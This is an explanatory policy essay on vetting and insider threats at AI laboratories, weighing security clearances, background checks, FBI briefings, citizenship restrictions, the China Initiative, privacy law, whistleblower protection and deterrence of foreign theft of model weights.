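A security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. For a top-secret clearance, investigators check a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and past jobs, and interview people who know them. Automated systems then keep looking for new warning signs, such as arrests and debts.

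The main advantage of government vetting over a private background check is access to intelligence files, which might show that an applicant is secretly working for a foreign service. Clearances are most useful against these planted applicants, but the vetting can also reveal debts or relationships that would help a foreign service recruit someone. Clearances do not prevent careless talk, and Fuchs, Manning and Snowden all disclosed secrets after passing formal vetting.

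A company can obtain clearances for its researchers only if they need classified information for their work and the company has a government sponsor and approved facilities. Weights and training methods aren't normally classified, so to require clearances across a laboratory, the government would have to classify some of the laboratory's work or create a new legal basis for vetting the people who do it. Clearances are also restricted to US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions.

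### Narrower checks

Some American industries already vet people without giving them security clearances. Anyone who enters the sensitive parts of a nuclear power plant unescorted must pass checks of their identity, employment, credit and FBI criminal record, as well as a psychological assessment. Supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. People who work with the most dangerous pathogens need approval from the FBI, which checks them against a fixed list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. Neither system requires citizenship, although the pathogen rules exclude nationals of a few countries unless they are permanent residents.

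A similar system for AI could cover everyone who can reach the weights, including data-centre technicians and cloud staff. *AI Security Priorities* calls for vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities. Such checks could catch false identities and undisclosed criminal records, and would be quicker and less intrusive than clearances. But they would miss a well-prepared planted applicant unless they included a search of intelligence files.

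A fixed list of disqualifying facts also lets employees see in advance what would exclude them, and it gives officials less room to reject someone on a vague suspicion. But it would make the system easier for a spy to prepare for.

### Threat intelligence and FBI briefings

An intelligence agency may know that a consultancy is fake or that a recruiter works for a foreign service. If it tells AI companies, they can warn staff and check whether anyone has already been in contact. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for the agenda *AI Security Priorities* ranked information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the agenda's authors work for a company that sells security assessments, and they disclosed that it could profit from several of the recommendations, but they didn't name information sharing as one of them.

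Companies could also warn one another about planted applicants, since one whom Anthropic rejects may apply to OpenAI the following week. But sharing information about people is riskier than sharing it about malicious software, because a wrongly accused applicant could sue and might never work in the field again. The Privacy Act also restricts what government agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents. Some intelligence is classified, so each company would need at least a few cleared employees to receive it.

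FBI briefings are the simplest form of help. An agent tells staff how recruiters operate, or privately warns an executive that a particular acquaintance may be working for a foreign intelligence service. Jensen Huang said he had never received such a warning. Briefings cost little and require no new law, but they help only people who want to protect the company.

| Proposal | Most useful against | Would mostly miss |
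|---|---|---|
| Full clearances | Planted applicants, hidden foreign ties | Careless talk |
| Narrower background checks | False identities, criminal records | Planted applicants with clean records |
| Shared threat intelligence | Known recruiters, false consultancies | Employees who volunteer |
| FBI briefings | Elicitation, approaches at conferences, romantic approaches | Employees who have decided to steal |

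None of these proposals does much about an employee who leaves for a competitor with files or ideas.

### Excluding foreign researchers

A citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become citizens. Still, a company would probably fall behind faster by losing even a third of its best researchers than by suffering an occasional theft.

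People excluded by government vetting might also go to work for a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government kept him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Most Chinese researchers want to stay in America. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

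People who favour restrictions reply that the danger is real even if nearly everyone is loyal. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the state can threaten their relatives in China.

This is a good argument for extra protection but a poor one for a general ban based on citizenship. Manning, Snowden and Levandowski were all Americans. Such a ban would also give managers a reason to watch the remaining staff less closely.

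How much a citizenship rule harms research depends heavily on how many jobs it covers. A company could probably find 50 suitable citizens to manage its weights with little harm, but it couldn't reserve its best training ideas for citizens without splitting up the teams that produce them. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended both attracting the best AI researchers from around the world and raising security requirements at AI companies. Those aims are compatible if the strictest rules apply to a few roles, but start to conflict once the rules cover most researchers.

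### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, often without alleging any theft.

Several of these cases failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his links with a Chinese university from NASA. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information in pursuing him. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after learning that the grant rules hadn't required him to disclose what they had accused him of hiding.

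MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 China Initiative cases and found in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, but that figure understates the initiative's success because many defendants were abroad or still awaiting trial. The charges are a better measure of how far the initiative had drifted from its purpose, since only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft.

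The department ended the initiative in February 2022. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 42% said they were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. People who fear the FBI are less likely to tell it about a suspicious approach, and the attempt to recruit the GE engineer failed because he cooperated with the bureau.

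The initiative also included solid cases, such as those against Xu and Xiaorong You, the chemical engineer who stole coating formulas. Both involved specific evidence about secret information. The initiative failed mainly when prosecutors treated undisclosed ties to China as a substitute for such evidence. A vetting programme that counted such ties against AI researchers could repeat the mistake without having to defend it in court.

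### Discrimination and privacy law

A company that decided on its own to keep Chinese-born researchers away from its weights would take a legal risk. Federal law bans employers from discriminating by race or national origin. Immigration law also bans discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. Both laws have exceptions for jobs where the government requires a security check or citizenship, so an employer may lawfully follow a government restriction that it could not lawfully impose on its own.

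Misreading such a rule can also lead to a lawsuit. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying because it wrongly believed that export controls excluded them. The department dropped the case in 2025. Clear federal rules on AI jobs would help companies avoid such mistakes, but badly designed rules would let them legally exclude people without good reason.

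Privacy laws limit vetting further. American employers need a person's consent to buy a background report and must tell them before using it against them. Federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, though employers lose little by this because the tests flag many innocent people. California stops most employers from penalising cannabis use outside work, except in jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. In the EU, employers generally need specific legal permission to process criminal records, which could complicate the background checks in the code.

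Vetting files are also dangerous if they leak. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. US officials blamed China. The files included many applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, roughly what an intelligence officer tries to learn before approaching someone. A central file on every leading AI researcher would cover fewer people but might be more useful to a spy.

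### Delay

A top-secret clearance has often taken eight months or more in recent years. If closed models are about a year ahead of open ones, a new researcher might wait for two-thirds of that lead before starting the most sensitive work. Many researchers would take a job elsewhere rather than wait that long.

Companies can reduce the disruption from clearance delays by giving new staff less sensitive work while they wait, and the government could process AI researchers first. Neither would help much if thousands of people needed clearances at once. Narrower checks for a few hundred people would cause far less delay, which is another reason to start with those who can copy the weights.

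### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Employees sometimes need to report that their company's security is weak, and to do so they usually have to describe something confidential. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says he had warned its board that the company was poorly protected against foreign espionage. He says a manager told him the warning was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denies this and has said that he shared internal information outside the company.

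US trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This may not cover an employee who reports that research documents are open to all staff, because that practice may be reckless but legal. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to deal with such risks. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect employees who report any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI.

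Security clearances could make it even harder for employees to raise concerns. If the government classified parts of AI research, an employee who told a journalist about them could go to prison. Officials could also end a critic's career by withdrawing a clearance. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, courts have generally refused to judge whether such a withdrawal was justified. Cleared staff can take complaints to inspectors general and congressional committees, but these may act slowly or not at all.

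Supporters of secrecy fairly reply that a company can't let each employee decide which secrets the public should know. Manning and Snowden both thought they were serving the public. A protected channel to an official outside the company would address most of this concern, because employees could report a danger without publishing the secret. Congress should create that channel before it imposes clearances, because the people who can best explain why it is needed may not be free to speak afterwards.

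### Why voluntary measures may not be enough

A company that spends money on security pays the full cost, but other people share the benefit. If a foreign government steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, most victims will have no connection with the developer. A company thinking only of its own profits will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that security at leading laboratories is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be left as a private business decision.

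Several other groups have called for more government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, mentions a congressional commission's formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", a national programme to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The original Manhattan Project isn't an encouraging example, because Fuchs and Hall both passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on it. The think tank IAPS (2025) expects foreign governments to target private AI companies more as export controls cut off other routes to the technology.

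After the arrest at OpenAI, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported researchers' calls for tighter controls on what employees can access. OpenAI could have introduced these controls at any time, and its staff had reportedly raised security concerns for years. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, so a duty that applied to all of them would remove part of the reason for delaying such controls. The duty wouldn't bind Chinese competitors, however, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites estimates that they are only 7–10 months behind.

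The objections are strongest against clearances for whole research teams. They are much weaker against a legal duty to vet the few hundred people who can access the weights, have two people authorise any copying, and report any theft to the government. Leading companies already do some of this, so a law would mainly stop them from making exceptions when a deadline approaches and allow inspectors to check compliance.

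### When the thief has left the country

Trade secret law works best while the suspect and the files are still within reach. Prosecutors can have someone arrested before a flight, as they did with Alfozan. In extraordinary circumstances, a company can ask a federal judge to order a drive seized without warning its holder. Both measures depend on discovering the theft in time.

After the thief leaves, prosecutors can still bring charges if part of the crime took place in the United States. But the United States has no extradition treaty with China, Iran or Saudi Arabia, so a suspect who stays in one of those countries is unlikely to face trial. The charges still make travel risky, and the FBI caught Xu because he went to Belgium.

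The law has more power over a company that uses the secrets and does business in America. In 2008 the Chinese radio maker Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential files with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and a jury awarded it $765 million in 2020, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 an appeals court confirmed that damages could cover Hytera's sales worldwide. The ruling set an important precedent, but it came 16 years after the theft, and a stolen AI method could be obsolete long before then.

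A foreign company or government that keeps a stolen model for its own use has much less to fear from an American court. The United States can block imports of goods made with stolen secrets, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power doesn't extend to data sent over the internet. Sanctions, like those on Ding's business partners, can cut a company off from American banks and suppliers, but they work only if the company needs those banks and suppliers. Courts also can't make the weights secret again once someone posts them online.

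Deterring a government therefore requires more than prosecuting its agents. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. Such deterrence has some precedent. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, China agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye later counted far fewer Chinese intrusions, though the decline had begun about a year before the agreement.

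The restraint doesn't seem to have lasted. Lohn (2026), testifying to the congressional commission on China, said that he now heard less optimism about it and that the Communist Party seemed to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology. The 2015 agreement covered only theft by computer, so it never applied to bribing an engineer to take files out on a portable drive.

A new agreement or threat could cover insiders too, but human spying is harder to attribute. When a Saudi or Chinese engineer takes files back to their home country, its government can call the theft a private crime, and that may be true. A government also can't respond to a theft it never hears about. California's law would let a company leave stolen weights unreported as long as nobody had been hurt, so requiring prompt, confidential reports of every known theft would be a useful first step towards deterrence.
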